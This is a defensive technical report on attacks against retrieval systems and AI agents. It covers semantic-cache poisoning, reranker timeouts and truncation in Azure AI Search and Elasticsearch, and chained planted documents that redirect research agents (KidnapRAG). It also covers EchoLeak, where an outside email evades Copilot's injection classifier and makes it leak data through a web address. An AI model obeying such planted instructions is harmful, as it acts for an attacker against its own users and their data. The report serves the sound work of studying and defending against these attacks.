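| Model in the target cache | Same model | Best other model | Worst other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% (GTE) | 50.7% (BGE) |
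| GTE | 92.1% | 78.6% (MiniLM) | 56.1% (BGE) |
| E5 | 94.0% | 86.9% (BGE) | 54.2% (MiniLM) |
| BGE | 93.1% | 81.7% (E5) | 49.8% (MiniLM) |

The main test used text tuned on BGE to attack a cache that used E5, the most favourable pair of different models. The average over all twelve such pairs, about 64%, is a better guide to what an attacker could expect after guessing the wrong model. An attacker can also prepare several requests on different models.

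### What an agent does with a cached answer

An agent can cache its tool calls too. On a hit it takes over the stored call and its result, and its later steps build on them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on tasks from a public benchmark of tool use, where the attack produced a hit 90.6% of the time. The agent's rate of choosing the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and its rate of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper defines the lower figures as the rates at which the agent ended up with the attacker's tool and result, but then the attack would have mostly failed, so they are probably the shares that stayed correct.)

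In a demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker first planted a cache entry whose stored response included an order to sell 5,000 shares. The victim later asked for investment advice based on recent news. The question matched the planted entry, and the agent placed the sell order on the victim's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and didn't trade. This single staged case doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Checking whether the account holder could sell shares would not have helped, because the order ran with the victim's own rights, but asking the victim to confirm the order probably would have.

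### LaCache

The attacker writes his own request but has less control over the model's answer. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) bases a defence on this difference. When a new question matches a stored one, a model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer to the new question. The system returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar enough to these tokens. Otherwise the model writes a full answer.

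Liang and colleagues tested LaCache on malicious requests that the language model had already obeyed. With CacheAttack's method, 80% of these matched the victim's question in an ordinary cache, but only about 0.4% got past LaCache. They also tested a simpler attack from *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the victim's question and adds text asking for a false answer. When the attack included an optimised prefix to improve the match, its success rate was 95% in an ordinary cache and 1% against LaCache. A variant that supplies false background information got 14% of its entries past LaCache.

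The defence also rejects some legitimate hits. In the main set-up, the share of paraphrased questions that received a stored answer fell from 100% to 93%, and with a different embedding model it fell from 95% to 85%. Each check took 108.5 milliseconds, or 68.6 with a faster way of generating the opening tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computation a cache saves, with the lower figure applying when answers are short and hits are few. This assumes that every legitimate hit passes the check. If 7.2% fail, as in the main set-up, the range becomes roughly 66% to 89%.

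LaCache is weaker when the false answer begins like the true one. An attacker who asked the model to give the standard answer first and then the false claim succeeded in 17% of attempts. Liang and colleagues argue that most of these replies contradict themselves, which makes them less convincing. Short factual errors may be a bigger problem. In one of their examples, the planted answer names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its similarity to the genuine answer is 0.824, above the 0.70 threshold for that set-up, so LaCache would have accepted it. An answer that gives twenty days of carry-over instead of five would probably pass too.

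### Defences compared on equal terms

In their September study, Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared several defences, each set to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. They tested CacheAttack's optimised text, Wu and colleagues' templates, and a new attack that rewrites the victim's question as fluent text that also steers the model towards a false answer. The table gives the share of planted entries that matched the victim's question, passed the defence and contained the attacker's answer.

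| Defence | Fluent rewriting | Templates | Optimised text | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% | |
| Stricter threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% | None |
| Secret text added to every question | 18.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | None |
| Language model as judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 4.4 seconds |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 108.5 ms |
| Deletion check | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.02 ms |

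The cache adds secret text to each question before embedding it, which makes the attacker's practice model less like the real one. In the CacheAttack study, the secret text lowered the hit rate by at most 21 points. In the September test, the threshold was also reset to suit the altered questions, which may explain why the secret text stopped all of the optimised text.

The study's own defence, the deletion check, removes parts of the stored question and measures whether the remainder is closer to the new one. If someone stored "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?", deleting the year brings it closer to a plain question about his death. The check then looks for signs that the deleted part influenced the stored answer, such as the same year appearing in it, and rejects the hit if it finds any. An attacker who knew the victim's exact wording and tuned their text against the check still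 succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the check.

The check is much less effective against accidental errors. On the search queries, it rejected only 3.5% of cache hits, although about 86% of the hits were invalid. It also depends on the cache comparing the attacker's whole input. Some applications match only the last message of a conversation, so an attacker could put instructions in an earlier one.

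### Caches in front of a document search

None of these experiments included a document search. The three studies of attacks and defences put the cache in front of a language model that answered from its training or called tools. Afiffy and colleagues write about RAG, but they measured how often hostile question-and-answer pairs ended up in the same group as genuine ones. Their cache, which compares new questions with the centres of these groups, cut that rate from 52.8% to 14.3%. The design implies that a cache hit skips the permission filter, however good the filter is, but it is unknown how often users would receive confidential material this way.

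LaCache would also work differently here, because the model needs the relevant passages to start an answer about the company's holiday rule. The system would therefore have to search, filter and rerank on every hit. The safeguards would then apply to the new opening, and the cache would still save the computation needed to write the rest. But the user would receive the stored answer, which could mention the redundancy plan after the first 20 tokens.

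A separate cache for each user stops one person's entries from reaching another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discuss this option but don't measure its overhead. If 400 employees each ask the holiday question once, the system generates one answer with a shared cache and 400 with separate caches. A cache for each tenant keeps most of the savings and separates customers, but it wouldn't have protected the redundancy plan, because both women work for the same company. Sharing entries only among people with identical permissions would have protected it. As with filters in a vector database, the application must take the user's identity from the signed-in session.

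Another option is to keep a shared cache and check permissions on each hit. The application would store the identifiers of every passage the generator received, cited or not, and return the cached answer only if the user may currently read them all. None of the four studies tested this. The check should be fast because it only looks up a few labels, but it would not stop a false answer based on documents that everyone may read.

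Stricter thresholds have been studied more, with mixed results. CacheAttack's success fell gradually as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.90. In Liang and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have excluded 62% of CacheAttack's hits and 98% of the strengthened template attack's, while keeping about 95% of the paraphrased questions. But the search for added text stopped once it reached 0.85, so an attacker who expected a higher threshold would keep searching. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. To keep every paraphrase, Liang and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.617 for MiniLM and 0.904 for GTE.

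A cache can also preserve the effect of a poisoned document. Suppose a planted page about holiday carry-over reaches the generator for only one in four phrasings of the question. Most employees would get the right answer without a cache. But if they share one, an attacker with an account can ask first, using a phrasing that works, and everyone who asks a similar enough question gets the false answer until the entry expires. Deleting the page doesn't remove the stored answer. Checks on the text of the stored question would miss the attack, because the question is ordinary.

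The application could refuse to cache any answer that draws on documents outsiders can write, and delete entries when their source documents change. None of the four studies measured either rule. Under the first rule, an assistant that reads only internal policies would lose few cache hits, but one that answers from the public web would lose nearly all of them. A separate cache for each user would be a better compromise for the web assistant, because an attacker could no longer store an answer for other people. A planted page could still mislead anyone whose own search retrieved it.

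## Rerankers that time out or read only part of a document

A cache hit skips the whole search, but even when the search runs, a passage can reach the generator without a complete relevance score because the reranker didn't respond in time or the passage was longer than the reranker can read. Microsoft and Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, document both behaviours in their products.

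### Azure AI Search

The reranker in Microsoft's Azure AI Search, called the semantic ranker, scores the top 50 results of the first search from 0 to 4. If it fails, the outcome depends on the application's semanticErrorHandling setting. The whole query returns an error if the setting is "fail", while "partial" makes the service return whatever results it has, which may be the first-stage results in their original order.

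Microsoft lists three reasons for a partial response. The ranker may have exceeded the application's time limit, which can't be shorter than 700 milliseconds. The service may have throttled the request because of overload, or some step of the ranking may have failed.

Microsoft's documentation gives conflicting defaults for this setting. In *Documents*, the reference page for searches sent as GET requests, the setting's description lists partial results as the default, but a definition further down lists failure. The page for POST requests, also titled *Documents*, lists failure in both places. Microsoft's sample semantic queries all use "partial" for this setting, so a developer who copies one gets the partial-results fallback whatever the default is. Teams can avoid relying on the default by choosing a value explicitly.

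The service reports a fallback by returning HTTP status code 206 (partial content) and two extra response fields, one for the reason and one for the type. The type matters because some partial responses are fully reranked and lack only extras such as extracted answers. But 206 is a success code, so a program that checks only for errors will treat the unranked list as a normal result.

A fallback can also persist across calls. Siddiqui (2024), in *[206 error AI Search]*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, reported getting the code on every call, although the service labeled the reason "transient". A Microsoft employee attributed such responses to capacity problems and suggested telling users that the system can't currently give its best answer. On the same forum, Chandrahasan described a chatbot that suddenly stopped working after the search service continued without the ranker. The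 chatbot's search client, a wrapper from the LangChain library, had raised an exception on the partial response. If an update made the client accept the code, the chatbot would start answering from unranked results, and its developer might not notice.

### Elasticsearch

By default, an Elasticsearch search fails if its text similarity reranker fails. In February 2025, *Optionally allow text similarity reranking to fail* (thecoop, 2025) added an optional setting, allow_reranker_failures, that lets applications ignore the error and pass the documents through as they are. Elastic lists the change in the release notes for version 8.19.0, but its reference page for the reranker, *Text similarity re-ranker retriever*, did not include the setting in April 2026.

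During the review, another developer asked how the user would learn that the results were not reranked, and thecoop left that for a second change. *Add phase failures to search responses* (thecoop, 2025) would add a field called phase_failures to the response, but it was still open in March 2026, 13 months later. An application that turns on the setting may therefore receive results that were not reranked, with no field to indicate this.

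| | Azure AI Search | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|
| Options when the reranker fails | Return an error, or return partial results | Return an error, or pass documents through unranked |
| Default | Microsoft's pages disagree | Return an error |
| Is the caller told of a fallback? | Yes, by a status code and two fields | Proposed, but not merged by March 2026 |

### What a fallback lets through

Neither company describes an attack that uses the fallback, so the security risk is an inference from how the products work. The fallback removes only the protection that the reranker gave. In Azure AI Search, a permission filter is part of the search query and runs before the semantic ranker, so a ranker failure should not expose the redundancy plan to the employee asking about holidays.

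That protection can be large. In the CRCP study, chunking and reranking together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88.20% to 13.25%. If a system fell back on 2% of requests, the average success rate would rise to

0.98 × 13.25% + 0.02 × 88.20% = 14.7%.

This slightly overstates the effect, because chunking would still run during a fallback. But an attacker who could cause a fallback on every request would face a much weaker system. A user with an account might do this by sending many queries at once, since throttling is one of Microsoft's three reasons for a fallback. Whether it works would depend on the service's capacity and any per-user limits. The fallback would also have to happen when the victim asks a question, not only on the attacker's own requests.

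A fallback matters more when the reranker considers many more candidates than the generator receives. Elasticsearch's reranker considers ten candidates by default. If the generator also receives ten, a failure changes only their order. If the reranker considers 100 and the generator receives five, a failure can let in a planted passage that the reranker would have ranked fortieth. The fallback can also work against an attacker, because a passage that relies on an instruction to an LLM reranker gains nothing when that reranker doesn't run.

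An application may also use the reranker's score to discard weak passages, and a fallback leaves it without that score. Suppose the holiday assistant uses Azure and discards passages that score below 2, the score Microsoft describes as somewhat relevant. After a fallback, the passages have only their first-stage scores, and hybrid search scores are on a different scale. The top result in Chandrahasan's example scored about 0.03. The developer may not have planned for this case. If the code compares the first-stage score with 2, it discards every passage and the assistant has nothing to answer from. If the code skips the comparison when the reranker's score is missing, it lets every passage through.

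### A 900-token chunk scored on 512

Language models and rerankers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Elastic's own cross-encoder, Elastic Rerank, reads at most 512 tokens, including both the question and the passage. If the employee's question takes 12 tokens, 500 remain for the passage. If the chunk is 900 tokens long, roughly 560 English words, the reranker doesn't read 400 of them (44%), but the generator then reads all 900.

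Longer questions leave less room for the passage. Elastic Rerank shortens whichever text is longer, unless both exceed 255 tokens, in which case it shortens both. A 200-token question therefore leaves 312 tokens for the passage, and a 300-token question leaves about 255, or 28% of the chunk. A question could get that long if an employee pastes in an email or an application adds earlier messages from the conversation.

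A reranker that reads only the start of a page may rank a genuine page low because the carry-over rule is in the last paragraph. A planted page can rank high by beginning with an accurate account of the holiday rules and putting a false claim or an instruction to the generator near the end. Such text often lowers a passage's relevance score, but it has no effect on the score if the reranker never reads it.

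Elastic's default chunks avoid most of the problem because they contain 250 words, or about 400 tokens, and so fit unless the question exceeds about 112 tokens. However, chunk size is measured in words and the limit in tokens. Text full of product codes or rare names, which an attacker who writes the page can include deliberately, could plausibly average two tokens per word. A 250-word chunk would then take up about 500 tokens, and the reranker would have to cut it for most questions.

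Azure's semantic ranker accepts longer text. According to Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*, a model takes up to 2,000 tokens of each document and condenses them into a summary, which the ranker scores. The title and keywords can each use up to 128 tokens, the main text gets the rest, and the service ignores anything beyond the limit. The 900-token chunk would fit, but before November 2024 the summary was limited to 256 tokens, so the ranker scored that chunk on at most 28% of its length. Microsoft also equates a token with about ten characters, whereas Elastic's figures work out to about four for ordinary English. A team with chunks near the limit should therefore test where the text gets cut off.

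A classifier that looks for planted instructions has the same weakness if it reads only the start of a passage, and the consequences are worse. A reranker that misses the end of a passage may misjudge its relevance, but the classifier may miss an instruction that an attacker has hidden there. If it reads only the first 512 tokens, it can't detect an instruction that begins at token 600, however accurate it is on the text it reads. Accuracy measured on short texts such as product listings doesn't reveal this gap.

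Some applications add unchecked text after reranking and filtering. They search and score short chunks because these match questions more precisely, then give the generator the whole section around each match. The reranker and classifier may process all of a 400-token chunk, while the generator receives 2,000 tokens, including text that neither has processed.

### Failing open and failing closed

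Failing closed costs availability, because the user gets no answer, and the cost grows with the number of stages. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and depends on four separate services: a search engine, a permission service, an instruction classifier and a reranker. If each fails independently on 0.5% of requests and all four fail closed, then

0.995⁴ = 98.0%

of questions get an answer and about 200 people a day see an error. If only the reranker fails open, the number falls to about 150, and roughly 50 people get answers from unranked passages instead. For an assistant that searches only documents written by trusted staff, that's usually a good trade.

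A permission check should fail closed, but this doesn't have to reduce availability much. If the rule is a condition in the search query, the database returns either permitted chunks or an error, and there is no separate permission service to time out. In the example, removing that service would reduce errors by about 50 a day without weakening the check.

The choice is harder for an instruction classifier, which usually runs as a separate model and can be slow. If it fails open, an attacker who can overload it gets planted text through, and if it fails closed, the same attacker can take the assistant offline. When the classifier fails closed, a planted document that crashes it could also block every question that retrieves that document.

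Dropping passages instead of refusing the whole question reduces both problems. If the classifier can't score one passage, the application drops it and answers from the others. If the classifier is down, the application can drop passages from sources that outsiders can write to, such as the web and incoming email, and keep those from trusted editors. The employee would still learn the holiday rule from the staff handbook. An assistant that searches only the public web would have to refuse every question or accept the risk of using unchecked passages.

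Upgrading software can change its default settings. Before version 8.19.0, a query in ES|QL, Elasticsearch's query language, failed if any error occurred. Now it returns partial results by default, and Elastic warns that callers must check the is_partial field. Partial results lack data rather than a ranking, but this can also matter, for example if the missing document is the genuine policy that contradicts a planted one. An administrator can restore the old behaviour with one setting.

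### Scoring all the text that the generator reads

The simplest remedy for truncation is to keep each chunk, together with the question, within the smallest input limit of any model that scores it. Halving the 900-token chunk would be enough for Elastic Rerank. Smaller chunks also slightly weaken some poisoning attacks, but they separate more rules from their exceptions.

Alternatively, the application can score a long chunk in overlapping windows. Two windows of 500 tokens that overlap by 100 cover the 900-token chunk exactly, and the overlap reduces the chance that a sentence is split between windows. Scoring 50 such chunks takes 100 runs of the reranker instead of 50. Elastic recommends reranking no more than 30 results when the model runs on ordinary processors, so a team may have to consider fewer candidates to make room for the extra runs.

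How the application combines the window scores depends on the stage's purpose. For relevance, it usually takes the highest score, because a passage is useful if any part of it answers the question. This leaves a security gap, since one high-scoring window also brings in the rest of the chunk. The application can prevent this by giving the generator only the windows that scored well. Elastic's chunk rescorer similarly splits a long document and sends only its best chunk to the reranker. Elastic presents it as a way to improve relevance and reduce costs, and it doesn't protect the generator if the application still passes on the full document.

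A classifier should also scan every window, and the application should reject the passage if any window looks suspicious. Scanning more windows causes more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean windows and its errors are independent, scanning five passages of one window each raises a false alarm on 4.9% of questions (1 − 0.99⁵). With two windows per passage, the rate is 9.6%. Dropping only the flagged passage reduces the harm from these errors.

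To handle fallbacks, the application can record whether the reranker scored each passage and how many of the passage's tokens it read. Azure returns the reranker's score in a separate field, so the application can check for it on every passage instead of relying on the status code alone. In Elasticsearch, the application could run the first search and then call the reranking model itself. It would then receive any error directly, but this would add a network request. The application can then use fewer unscored passages, leave out those from untrusted sources, or tell the user that the answer may be less reliable.

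A team can check these rules on a test system by blocking the reranker and the classifier one at a time and examining the prompts the generator receives. The team can also put a harmless marker phrase at the end of a long document to see whether text beyond the limit gets through.

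## Agents that search again on what they have read

Some systems search several times for one answer and use what they have read to write the next query. If that query comes from a planted document, the reranker can work correctly on every search and still let planted text through.

### Designs beyond a single search

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts RAG designs into four groups. Sequential RAG searches once and then answers, like the holiday assistant in the first section. Branching RAG drafts several candidate answers from the retrieved passages and picks one. SuRe, for example, has a model summarise the support for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the best summary.

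Conditional RAG first decides whether to search. Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier as a router, sending some questions to the search and letting the model answer others from its training. As with a cache hit, a question that skips the search also skips the filters and the reranker, but the model receives no documents.

Looping RAG systems can search more than once. IRCoT searches and drafts a response. If the draft contains no answer, IRCoT uses it as the next query. FLARE drafts an answer first and searches only if the model assigned its own words a low probability. RQ-RAG splits a question into smaller ones.

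Agentic RAG lets the model write its own queries and decide when it has read enough. ReAct is a widely used pattern in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats. Deep-research agents, which write long reports from many web searches, often work this way.

### When the planted page is the relevant one

*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) places the reranker after each search to rank the results against the agent's current query instead of the user's original question. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that reranking consistently improved recall and accuracy. In one comparison, accuracy rose by about 20% and the agent needed 11% fewer searches.

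Suppose the employee asks an agent whether she can carry unused holiday into next year. The agent searches for the carry-over rule and finds a planted page, which claims that the answer depends on her "leave band" under a made-up scheme. The agent then searches for leave bands. No genuine document mentions them, so a second planted page is the best match, and the reranker correctly puts it first. That page says her band may carry over twenty days.

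The reranker could have stopped this attack at the first page, which had to compete with the real holiday policy. It was unlikely to stop the second page, because even a better reranker would have ranked that page first. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this kind of attack research-trajectory hijacking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out that repeated searching also gives an attacker more opportunities. If each search had an independent 5% chance of returning a planted page, an agent that ran ten searches would retrieve at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

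The reranker could compare documents with the user's question instead of the agent's query. *Question's Gambit* (2026) does this for the agent's first documents. It searches for several clues from the question, merges the results and scores each document against the whole question. The agent then writes its own later queries, which a planted page can influence.

Scoring every search this way would discard useful documents. If the employee asks which holiday rules apply in the office her manager is moving to, the agent has to find the office first and then the rules for that country. If the office is in Portugal, the agent may need a page on Portuguese holiday law that mentions neither the manager nor the move. *AgentIR* (2026) prompts a model to rank passages by both relevance to the current query and usefulness for the full question. The prompt includes the correct answer, so it can help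 prepare training data but can't run in a live system. Both designs aim to improve search results, and their value as defences would need separate tests.

### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, published in May 2025, covers 13 attacks, seven defences and five question sets. By default, the system gives GPT-4o mini the five passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions for three attacks: the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, a planted instruction to give the attacker's answer, and CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as outdated.

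| Design | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| Sequential (AAR) | 66% | 100% | 89% |
| Branching (SuRe) | 48% | 67% | 63% |
| Conditional (Adaptive-RAG) | 55% | 94% | 83% |
| Looping (IRCoT) | 60% | 94% | 87% |
| Looping (RQ-RAG) | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Looping (FLARE) | 11% | 4% | 12% |

Whether a system searches repeatedly predicts little about its safety, since IRCoT was as exposed as plain RAG and FLARE was the safest of all. IRCoT stops when its draft contains an answer, and a planted passage supplies one on the first search, so IRCoT probably seldom searched again.

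Zhang, Xin and colleagues say FLARE resists the attacks because it skips unnecessary searches, and they call adaptive retrieval a promising defence. Their evidence comes mostly from FLARE, since Adaptive-RAG also decides whether to search but did little better than plain RAG. FLARE can also be less accurate than plain RAG. On the version of Natural Questions with the most added correct texts, it answered 75% to 78% correctly under the seven attacks that aim at a specific wrong answer, while plain RAG answered 86% to 97% correctly under six of them. FLARE would probably lose more accuracy on questions about a company's own rules.

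The expanded question sets add either five or 30 correct texts for each target question. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate against plain RAG fell from 62% to 11% with five added texts and to 3% with 30. CorruptRAG-AK's success rate fell from 88% to 50% with five added texts and to 20% with 30, and on MS MARCO it still succeeded 44% of the time with 30.

The original rates were high partly because planted text had almost no competition. Zhang, Xin and colleagues measure retrieval with F1, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are planted with the share of planted passages that are retrieved. PoisonedRAG scored 1.00 on HotpotQA, so the generator received five planted passages and nothing else. On Natural Questions, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.48 with five added texts, so about half the retrieved passages were then genuine.

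They suggest adding correct texts to a collection as a simple defence. But each text they added began with the exact target question, as PoisonedRAG's do. An operator who doesn't know which question an attacker will choose can't prepare 30 such texts for it, although a page of frequently asked questions might help with the common ones.

TrustRAG, the strongest defence in the benchmark, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5% on the original Natural Questions. But on HotpotQA with 30 added texts, it wrongly flagged at least 94% of the genuine passages, probably because texts that start with the same question form the kind of tight cluster it is designed to detect.

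### Agents and ordinary poisoning

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *KidnapRAG* that agents that search repeatedly resist ordinary poisoning better than systems that search once. An agent can notice that a passage conflicts with the others or has little to do with the question, ignore it and search again.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) supports this with an independent test. Korn planted one CorruptRAG-AK document for each of 921 questions and gave GPT-5 mini either a single search or tools to search any number of times. The first search returned the planted document nearly every time for both systems. On questions each system had answered correctly before the attack, the single-search system gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time and the agent 43.8%. Untuned false passages, when retrieved, misled the single-search system on 49.3% of these questions and the agent on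 14.9%. The agent therefore removed about half of the risk from a tuned document and a larger share of the risk from an untuned one, but Korn's attacker hadn't adapted the text to an agent.

Agents may also avoid planted pages because they reword questions. The 2025 benchmark included a chat system that rewrites the user's last message into a complete question before searching. With GPT-4o mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded 44% of the time in this system, compared with 62% in plain RAG, and the planted instruction succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 94%. However, *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites *InceptionRAG* (2026) as evidence that systems still reliably retrieve well-designed planted documents after rewriting.

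### KidnapRAG

KidnapRAG, published in July 2026, exploits the agent's ability to search again. The attacker can use the service like anyone else and publish pages that the agent's search will index, but has no access to the model, its instructions or the retriever. Many services display their search queries, so the attacker first asks the target question and notes the queries shown.

The attack then needs three kinds of document. A bait document matches one of the observed queries and directs the agent to search for an invented subject. Chain-link documents match that search and direct the agent to further invented subjects, and a final document supplies the attacker's answer. Only the bait depends on the question, so Choi and colleagues wrote the other documents once and reused them. Those documents needed no search optimisation because nothing else in the collection matched the invented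 queries.

The tests covered two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, with two models each. Every attack could plant five documents for each query the agent issued, and each document began with a copy of that query. The table shows KidnapRAG's success rate, with the rate of the best of five earlier attacks in brackets.

| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
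| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% (30%) | 66% (46%) | 54% (37%) |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 64% (16%) | 78% (21%) | 62% (18%) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% (4%) | 57% (6%) | 46% (3%) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% (9%) | 53% (7%) | 39% (10%) |

KidnapRAG succeeded 53% of the time on average across the twelve combinations, and PoisonedRAG 5%. Choi and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks largely failed is true of WebThinker but not of ReAct with Qwen2.5, where an older mixture of planted instructions succeeded 30% to 46% of the time.

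The choice of target answer probably widened the gap. In these tests, the attacker tried to make the agent output a fixed harmful response unrelated to the question. PoisonedRAG normally promotes a plausible wrong answer, which an agent has more reason to accept. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents believe ordinary falsehoods, and Korn's 43.8% is probably closer for well-written ones.

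The sequence of searches matters as much as the text. Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of document into one, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% for ReAct with Qwen2.5 and from 51% to 6% for WebThinker with QwQ. The chain-link documents mattered more for some agents than others. ReAct with Llama gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time with no chain-link documents and 64% with three, while QwQ's rate rose from 19% to 51%. Adding a fourth lowered both rates.

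Hiding the agent's searches from users would help a little. When the attacker could not see them, its average success rate against WebThinker fell from 45% to 31%, still well above that of any earlier attack under the same restriction. Users would also lose a way to check the agent's work, so hiding the searches is a poor tradeoff for most services.

### Defences at each step

Choi and colleagues applied three defences at every step of the search. Sandwich repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, Spotlighting marks retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and RAGDefender filters the retrieved passages. These are KidnapRAG's success rates on HotpotQA.

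| Agent and model | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |

Choi and colleagues' attack survives these defences better than earlier attacks do in most settings, but Spotlighting still halved its average success rate, and RAGDefender cut it by about four-fifths with both WebThinker models. The defences are more useful than the paper's emphasis on the attack's survival suggests, though none is reliable across agents.

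*InceptionRAG* explains why filters that inspect one document at a time might struggle. An attack that puts its whole false answer in one document leaves traces, such as conflicts with the surrounding passages, but a document that only recommends another search may not conflict with any of them. KidnapRAG's documents give the agent explicit commands, though, so a classifier trained to spot instructions might catch them. An attacker could avoid that by prompting the next search with a natural reference, like the leave band in the holiday example, but the agent might then follow it less often.

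### Without a reranker

The KidnapRAG study, the 2025 benchmark and Korn do not describe a reranker in their experiments. Their results show how often planted text works once it has outranked other text on vector similarity. A reranker could lower these success rates considerably in systems that search once, as the CRCP study suggests.

For KidnapRAG, a reranker would probably help most against the bait, which has to compete with genuine pages. But the bait can get through on any of the agent's searches. If the reranker stopped it on half of them, independently each time, and the agent made three searches of its own, at least one bait document would get through 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). An LLM reranker might even rank the bait higher because of the commands in it. Once the agent searches with the invented queries, there are no genuine pages for the reranker to rank above the planted documents.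 A minimum score wouldn't help much either, because the planted documents match those queries closely. These are predictions from how the stages work, and nobody has measured them.

A check across search steps could compare each new query with the user's question and flag search terms that come from a single untrusted page. Agents also pick up new terms from their reading during legitimate research, so the check would raise false alarms. Choi and colleagues leave such consistency checks to future work.

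Another option is to limit which pages the agent may read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that on many common topics, agents keep relying on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An attacker who edits those pages doesn't need to know the user's wording or the agent's queries. Dropping user-generated content blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

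## Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Workplace assistants pose a similar choice over email, because employees want to search their mailboxes but anyone can email them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, searches email alongside a company's internal files. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot send out the company's confidential data. In early 2026, with no attacker involved, Copilot summarised emails that customers had told it not to process.

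### An outside email among internal files

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the 2025 flaw, which Ravia's team at Aim Labs discovered. Copilot answers an employee's questions using her mailbox, her stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but a mailbox also contains messages from strangers. An attacker without an account or upload rights could therefore add text to the searchable collection by sending an email.

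Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can write to the collection. When the collection includes email, anyone who knows an employee's address can do so by sending a message, unless a spam filter stops it. A permission filter doesn't help, because the employee is the recipient and is allowed to read the email.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, the attacker can't ask Copilot anything or see its answers, so he has to wait until the employee asks a question that retrieves his email. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but she does have to use Copilot.

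### Covering many topics

An email about one subject comes up only for questions on that subject. Ravia writes that an attacker can reach more questions by sending many emails, or one long email that the system cuts into chunks. Aim Labs chose the long email. Each section named a different workplace topic, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. The employee's question about unused holiday might well have retrieved the section on leave.

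The repetition also protected the attack against chunking, because each section contained both a topic for the retriever to match and the instructions for the model. A single chunk could therefore work without the rest of the email. CRCP, the attack on chunked and reranked systems, gets a similar result by optimising the text.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each section of the email is retrieved for 1% of an employee's questions. If the email has 20 sections on topics that don't overlap, it is retrieved for 20% of her questions. If she asks five questions a week, the chance that at least one retrieves the email is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵) for an email with one section. The attacker can also write to many employees and needs only one of them to ask a matching question.

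Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the test email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often. His team didn't know which search method or embedding model Copilot used. They had considered a subtler approach using slightly altered copies of a text, which could be far apart in the embedding space while a language model still understood them all. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, small changes to a text's characters had lowered its similarity to the original to as little as 0.7. The team couldn't plan where the copies would be in that space without knowing Copilot's embedding model, but the plain list of topics worked anyway, so keeping the model secret gave Copilot little protection.

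### Controls that let the attack through

Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the language model to catch planted instructions. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as an ordinary request to its recipient, with no mention of an AI system. Work email is full of requests to find, compile or send information, so a classifier that blocked them all would block much ordinary email. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers. The off-the-shelf detectors in the product-search study had similar trouble with text that resembled ordinary shopping advice.

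Once the email was in the prompt, it instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and include it in a web address in the answer. Any request to that address would send the information to the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a program that runs with more rights than the person who started it.

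A permission filter can't detect this because it checks each passage separately, and the employee is allowed to read both the stranger's email and the internal files. The harm comes from putting both in one prompt for a model that can also cause data to leave the company.

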